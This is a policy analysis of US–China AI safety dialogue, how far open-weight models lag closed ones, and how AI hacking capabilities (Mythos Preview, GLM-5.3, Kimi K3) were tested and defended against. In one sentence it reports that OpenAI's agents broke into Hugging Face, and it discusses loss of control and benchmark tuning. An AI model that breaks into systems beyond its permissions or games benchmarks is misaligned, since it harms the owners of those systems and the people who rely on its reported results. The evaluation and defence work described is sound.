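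## What dialogue has achieved and could achieve

The principle that humans should control nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that passed from unofficial talks to the two governments. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue agreed on it first, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima in November 2024. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the dialogue's American delegation, said two months later that the group was proud of this, according to the transcript of Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

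### Where the nuclear agreement came from

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* came out before the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024. It lists human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons among the points on which both teams agreed.

But the American government could have arrived at the idea of human control over nuclear weapons without the dialogue. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The US made its own commitment in 2022. It reportedly sought one from China before the presidents met near San Francisco in November 2023 but didn't get it, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts.

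It is unclear why China agreed in 2024 after holding back in 2023. Lawfare offers some possible reasons for its earlier caution. Officials from the two countries had hardly discussed military AI, the US was offering nothing new in return, and people tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it. Years of discussion between experts could have helped with the first and third problems. The experts' ideas could also plausibly have reached the Chinese government, because its foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including some at Tsinghua, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

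Other explanations fit the same facts. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the official Geneva talks with producing the agreement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

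In Lima, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, declined to explain China's change of position and said reporters would have to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). One reporter reminded him that China had refused that autumn to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that would have kept AI out of nuclear launches. China may have objected to something else in the text, but it refused months after the experts had reached their understanding, so that understanding was not enough by itself to change Beijing's public position.

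Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further than Kahl and traced the presidents' agreement to the two teams' glossary of AI terms. The teams had published the glossary in August 2024, three months before Lima. Forrest has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and no official from either government has publicly confirmed it. An account from someone who prepared Xi for the Lima meeting would be much better evidence. It seems reasonable to think the dialogue made the agreement somewhat easier to reach, but nobody has yet shown that it caused the agreement.

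Track 2 ideas can also fail to influence policy. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, gives an example from a closely related subject. In 2021, Chinese and American experts warned that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems could lead to escalation by mistake, and called for attention to the danger. Their points never appeared in any US–China policy outcome. Considering only the Lima agreement would therefore overstate how often Track 2 ideas influence policy.

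Governments influence the experts too. After Lima, the Brookings–Tsinghua group based its own discussion of AI and nuclear weapons on the presidents' text, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

The dialogue may also have had a less visible effect on its participants. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, recalled at the Brookings event that each side wrote memos early on about how AI systems fail. If officials in either country believe that their counterparts in the other don't understand these failures and will rush ahead, they have a reason to cut corners themselves. Meserole thinks the memos helped participants argue against this reasoning. His explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from one of the organisers.

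### What thirteen experts thought was feasible

In September 2026, before Xi visited Washington, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a small poll by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. It compared the views of six people who worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks with those of seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden.

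Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5, first for feasibility and then for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

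The former officials and the safety and Track 2 group both thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close flaws in open-source software. The safety and Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

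- the risk that current or near-future models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel's history of earlier talks suggests why the former officials were so pessimistic. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement depended on judging a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to do, and it soon broke down.

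People who work in Track 2 dialogues have had different experiences, partly because, unlike officials, they can choose their counterparts. The former officials among them are probably better at predicting what governments will do, and the safety specialists probably know more about which risks matter.

The poll is very small. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average for that topic would have risen by 0.57 points. Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals. The official-talks group was entirely American, though feasibility depends equally on what Beijing would accept.

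### Lessons from the sea

The Cold War offers a fairly successful precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of harassment between their ships and aircraft. Captains had to avoid interfering with the other navy's formations and could not simulate attacks on its ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, though in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea.

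The US and China signed a weaker agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in 1998. Under it, the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea, but they have no detailed rules for captains. It didn't prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane in 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot and led to an 11-day dispute over the American crew. China also cancelled the MMCA meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. This history is good evidence that the two countries can return to a narrow dialogue after a crisis, but it gives little reason to think that the dialogue prevents crises.

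The comparison with AI works best for companies that run their own agents, because a government can ask the company to stop, much as an admiral can order a captain to stand down, but neither government has that kind of influence over a criminal who has downloaded a model.

The work on nuclear vocabulary is another useful precedent. Xiao Qian told the Brookings audience that the five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years of difficult discussions to publish a joint glossary in 2022. She found this encouraging because it showed that rivals can agree on sensitive terms. A glossary of AI incidents would need to be ready much sooner, because ten years is a very long time in AI.

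### The proposals of 2026

The proposals for official talks differ mainly in how much each government would eventually have to give up. MacCarthy and Schonander ask for the least. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The experts would discuss hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would not exchange commitments. They could eventually discuss red lines or limits on releases, but only after building some trust.

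The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a more structured plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It proposes a standing dialogue modeled on the MMCA, in which the two sides would define AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The plan would fill several gaps in the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The reviews might be the most valuable part, because even when a warning arrives too late, reviewing it can help both sides prevent the next accident.

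Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the two governments start simply, by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and says they could expand the arrangement from there. She also proposes that they notify each other about vulnerabilities in AI systems. She thinks the main obstacles are political, not technical, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

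The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wants the talks to address loss of control directly. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the Americans begin by briefing the Chinese on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The governments would then discuss "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced models if methods for controlling them fall behind. The think tank listed five goals for September: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that both countries should openly publish research on controlling AI, and a statement from the two presidents.

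The governments announced an incident channel and plans for another session later that month. The think tank and Xiao had both proposed such a channel only weeks before, but their proposals may not have prompted it, since officials may already have been planning one. Agreement on pacing looks much harder. Bessent said on September 8 that the US could not pause because China wouldn't.

The Asia Society analysis focuses more on who would carry out any agreement. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little authority, and the agencies with authority lack that expertise. CAISI cannot stop a release, for instance, and China's CnAISDA network doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. The analysis estimates that technical channels between expert bodies, under political supervision, would take at least one or two years to develop. Those channels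 would be well suited to work on shared tests.

Experts disagree about whether the US sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander say it did, while China sent political officials. The Asia Society analysis describes the American delegation, too, as diplomats and White House staff without enough technical capacity. Hass, who has helped run US–China diplomacy from the White House, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation. All three accounts support settling the agenda and delegations in advance, whichever proposal the governments prefer.

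### Objections to talking

Critics worry, with some reason, that China could use safety talks to acquire American technology. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, warn organisers that participants could accidentally spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Chinese researchers have also argued that they need access to models to assess the models' safety, which officials in Washington can easily read as a request for the technology itself. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

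Organisers can reduce the risk by choosing subjects carefully. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* favours safety methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving dangerously. The Center for American Progress argues that the US might gain from publishing research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to improve the safety of their open-weight models, which Americans also download. This argument is fairly persuasive for methods of preventing accidents, but weaker for any method that also makes a model more useful to an army.

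China could also demand something in return for taking part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which restricts American exports to it. Including it in technical talks could therefore lead to pressure to take it off the list. But the list doesn't forbid conversation, so officials could meet the academy's scientists without removing it, provided they don't pass on controlled technology. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the US should also refuse to trade chips for safety promises. Keeping export controls separate from AI safety will take some discipline while trade negotiators run the AI talks.

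Distrust is a more serious obstacle. The NSCAI, which wanted China to make the nuclear commitment, expected Chinese and Russian promises on autonomous weapons to be "empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Kimmel adds that either government might want to be seen talking without reaching any results, to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

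The usual response to concerns about distrust is that cooperation can depend on self-interest instead. Edelman describes the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue this way, and the Center for American Progress makes the same case for official talks. The argument works well for accident warnings, because a government that reports an accident may avoid retaliation, and for safety measures that a country would take anyway. It is much weaker for agreements to pace AI development or withhold a model's weights, because a company that keeps its promise can lose customers to one that doesn't. Those agreements would need a way to check compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this problem by leaving out such commitments, which makes their proposal more realistic but limits what it could achieve.

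Talks between governments can also leave out the people who know most about the models. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" generally means companies are not invited. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers while staying alert to the companies' own interests, and Godek and Elmgren would give industry seats in the subgroups they propose. Kimmel suggests a public call for comments, like the one the US government held for its new trade board with China. A call for comments is easy to organise, but it can't replace including someone in the talks who knows how a lab decides to release a model. Companies that publish weights should be among those consulted, because much of what closed developers know concerns models they host themselves.

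Another danger is that testers teach each other how to attack. A tester checking whether a model will help make a pathogen needs to know which questions matter, so a good set of questions is partly a guide to the subject. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but would not have them share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risk, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

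The US already separates methods from secrets in this way. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and the company also worked together on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing its methodology with other developers. Chinese and American testers could similarly compare how they choose experts, score answers and decide which results are worrying, while each side keeps its questions private. Their results would be less comparable, since a pass on one side's questions might not equal a pass on the other's.

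### What talks could do about published models

No agreement between governments can bring back weights that people have already downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander want joint research on making safeguards last after release, but they would not use the talks to press China to restrict future open releases. They expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and note that the US itself encourages open models. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

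Governments can also reduce the harm a published model does. If testers find that Kimi K3 can exploit a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the software's maintainers. Once users install the patch, it protects them from that attack whichever model the attacker uses, even if someone has removed the model's refusals. This is one of the two topics Kimmel's former officials thought feasible. It would still require close cooperation, and intelligence agencies in both countries have reasons to keep some flaws secret.

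An incident channel could help investigators find out whether criminals are using the same altered model in both countries. Each government could then ask cloud companies on its territory to stop hosting it. This wouldn't affect copies on private machines, but the largest models need expensive hardware that most criminals would have to rent.

Shared tests on downloaded weights would also avoid much of the dispute over technology transfer, because neither side would need to ask the other for access. The results would come too late to change the tested release, but they could affect the next one. Testers would have had about three months between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

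## How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary mostly because people tested different things and counted the months differently.

### From test scores to months

Testers calculate an open model's lag by scoring many models on the same tasks, finding the earlier leading model whose score it matches, and counting the time between the two release dates. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On the UK AI Security Institute's shorter cyber tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on February 5. That gives a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

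Estimates of the lag depend on how close a match the tester requires. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To allow for noise, its researchers randomly resample the benchmark results many times and recalculate every model's score each time. They count an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. Under this generous rule, the average lag between January 1 and May 28, 2026 was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's main score must be higher than the closed model's.

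Testers also measure the lag from different dates. The UK institute counts from the release of the matched model, while Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of the open model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released on August 7, 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on November 18, 2025. Ignoring other models and the uncertainty in the scores, the UK institute's method would give a lag of more than eight months, the time since a closed model reached about that level, and Epoch AI's would give about five months, the time since one surpassed it.

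A lag also grows until a better open model is released. The engineer Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in early November. It was still the best open model on December 3, by which time the lag had reached 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI*, a Japanese summary of his work. Epoch AI's figure includes this growth because it averages the lag over every day in its window, while the UK institute's figures apply only to the day of release.

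### What 400 points means

On the charts it draws with its item response method, CAISI stretches the capability scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. For a follower that is *g* points behind:

follower's odds = leader's odds × 10^(−*g*/400)

Suppose the gap is 400 points. If the leader solves a task 50% of the time, the follower's odds of solving it are 0.1, or a 9% chance. If the leader solves it 90% of the time, the follower solves it 47% of the time, and if the leader's rate is 99%, the follower's is 91%.

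The same gap can therefore look large on a hard test and small on an easy one. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and all the models compared with it scored at least 95%, so those tests are almost no help in telling which model is ahead. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. Their odds of solving a puzzle were about 2.4 and 0.65, a ratio of 3.7, which would be a gap of roughly 230 points if all the puzzles were equally hard.

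CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The scale treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at short puzzles and poor at long tasks gets a score somewhere in between. The lag calculated from that score may be wrong for both kinds of work.

### GLM-5.2 on five measures

Estimates of the lag can differ widely for a single model, as they do for GLM-5.2. The shortest lag in the table comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page by yaroslavvb. It applies the usual calculation to the Intelligence Index, a general score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

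| Measure | Closed model matched | Released | GLM-5.2's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 months | CAISI |
| Combined overall score | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.1 months | CAISI |
| Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.7 months | UK AI Security Institute |

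Z.ai made a bolder claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April, so the lag would be two months at most. But on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which puts it more than four months behind.

The UK institute's short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could solve to those that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5, which put it five months behind.

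In the simulated networks, which the institute calls cyber ranges, a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The range the institute describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier.

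Open models may fall further behind as jobs get longer, but the institute treats its results from ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing during a long job.

### Whether the gap is changing

The UK institute found that open models' lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The earlier figures come from internal tests that the institute has not published in detail, and the later ones are based on two models.

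Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, seem to show the lag growing. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. Its May 2026 figure was four months. According to *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months on October 16, 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

These figures don't show a steadily widening gap. The first two cover general ability, and the last covers only hacking. Epoch AI also changed its method between the first and second. Its October 2025 estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within that interval.

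The cyber figures from July and October are easier to compare, though the tests still differ. The lag may have been longer in October because closed models had improved abruptly in April 2026. The UK institute counts two models from that month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. The July figure could not show how long open developers would need to match the April models, because a lag can be measured only for levels that open models have already reached.

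Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. 4o4-ai's *import ai 452 scaling laws for cyberwar* describes a study that rated 291 hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals. The study put Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from similar data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

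Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At these rates, open models would catch up in about a year. That seems doubtful, because one or two strong releases can change a fitted rate a lot, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

Raschka's figures are the most recent. He uses an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models from different years, and for each open model he looks for an earlier closed one with an equal or higher score. On the day their weights came out, the lags were:

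- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024): 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1 (2025): 130 days
- Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026): 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026): 64 days
- Ergo (Amazon, December 2026): 175 days

The best Chinese open model was therefore about two months behind at release, and the best American one nearly six months. Raschka dates each model from the publication of its weights. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights, so counting from the model's launch would shorten the lag to 52 days.

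### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and called the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2's abilities.

The first test, ExploitBench, had 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so the testers probably used different runs or settings.

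The most serious result on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 may still be capable of it, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

In the second test, each model had ten attempts at a 32-step attack on the simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

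The testers concluded from one success in a simulation that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a working route built in by its designers.

The average of 17 steps understates the danger because, by a rough estimate, one attempt in ten succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who made twelve independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, each failure might alert someone, but the attacker could spread the attempts over a dozen companies.

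The assessment doesn't give Kimi K3's lag in months. CAISI placed the model on its cyber scale, but with a wide margin of error because the score rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on general tests. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish and found that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

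### Public tests flatter open models

Public tests may explain part of the contrast. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the model's score faster than its underlying skill. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on the public ones and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. The comparison uses only about 110 data points. One of its authors adds in a comment that few benchmarks test every model, so a missing model can change the measured gap.

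Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the score. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. On the new version it scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights hadn't been released yet, and the best models already available to download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. The firm also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so practice on public questions explains only part of the wider gap.

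In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to well-known benchmarks and somewhat weakened its other abilities by doing so. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the results on private tests partly support his suspicion.

### Distillation and unreleased models

Distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, may help followers catch up quickly because it is much cheaper than working out how to produce answers of that quality. A lab can't start until it has access to the leading model, so distillation can shorten a lag but not remove it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to train Kimi K3.

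The Decoder suggests that training on Claude's answers would explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of that skill. A model trained on them could match Claude at ordinary programming but remain far behind at writing exploits. If so, general benchmarks understate how far such a model lags at hacking.

The theory is plausible but doesn't fit every model. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, argues in Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed at most a fairly small part of Kimi K3's performance. He credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. Nobody outside Moonshot can settle how much distillation contributed without seeing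 the training data.

Unreleased models also make the published lag too short. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best ones. Testers will also find a shorter lag if they leave out restricted models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited on jc-aiwiki. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, such as the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without cyber restrictions, so the lag between the two countries' internal models is unknown.

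### Light testing and running costs

Some features of the tests make open models look worse than they are. The UK institute did not use special prompts or tools to improve the models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. When CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% higher. A criminal group that planned to use a model for months would probably put at least that much effort into improving its results.

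Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, although open models often cost much less per token. The UK institute estimates that a full 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if failure is partly bad luck, as it seems to be for Kimi K3, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

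The price advantage varies a lot between open models. In July 2026 an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same price per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

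These prices are for models that somebody else hosts. People who want to run a model privately, where nobody can monitor them, face a longer lag unless they have a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year.

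### Open against closed, China against America

The lag between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the lag between China and the United States. CAISI's charts compare the two countries' best models, whether open or closed, while Epoch AI and Raschka compare open models with closed ones.

In the summer of 2024, the lag between open and closed models had little connection to the lag between Chinese and American ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was a leading open model, and Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. By April 2026 the two lags were nearly the same. Kimi K2.6, China's best open model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while the preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, one of China's best closed models, scored 150.2.

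The lag between open and closed models and the lag between China and the US could diverge again. If Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China is already closer to the American frontier than the open–closed lag suggests. And if Moonshot kept its next flagship closed, the best new open model might come from a developer as far behind as Amazon, even though Chinese labs had kept pace with American ones.

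## How the months of lag were used in 2026

The lag between closed and open-weight models can help in two ways. It can give defenders preparation time, which is the part of the lag they can use to repair software before anyone can download a model able to break it. It can also give a developer that is behind, or its government, warning time, which is the part they can use to learn from trouble with the leading models before the developer's own models can cause the same trouble.

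### The head start from Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company didn't put the model on sale. It gave access to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix important software first. On June 2 it extended access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

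By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws the model had identified, while an earlier search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

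Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to the engineers' better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports, so readers can't tell from the Firefox figures how much depended on early access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle says its own system beat the model in several tests.

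Building a working attack from a flaw is a different skill from finding the flaw, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big improvement in building attacks. The restriction may have helped more by keeping that skill from attackers than by giving defenders a better tool for finding flaws.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

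That count came early in the process, since the industry normally gives maintainers 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, so maintainers who received a report after May 30 had less than 90 days before anyone could download a model that was very good at hacking.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is highly capable of building complete exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference could easily be chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and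 DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had come to a similar view of the model. If they are right, defenders had 143 days to prepare for this level of skill, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Closed models had improved again by then. eWeek reports that Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks on ExploitGym within six hours, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. Defenders with access to the newest models therefore still had some advantage.

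One programme can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what criminals would have done with access to Mythos Preview in those months. The 143 days also aren't a reliable guide to how long the next interval will be, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend.

### How a fix gives away a flaw

Releasing a security fix can help attackers as well as users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. The flaw remains open on every machine that hasn't installed the update. Firefox's developers add a further delay by putting fixes into a public code repository before they send the update to users.

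Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a security fix into a working attack. In a study reported in June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It finished the first within an hour, 18 days before the Firefox release containing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026). Anthropic found that its publicly available models, with their safeguards turned off, could also build such exploits, though fewer of them.

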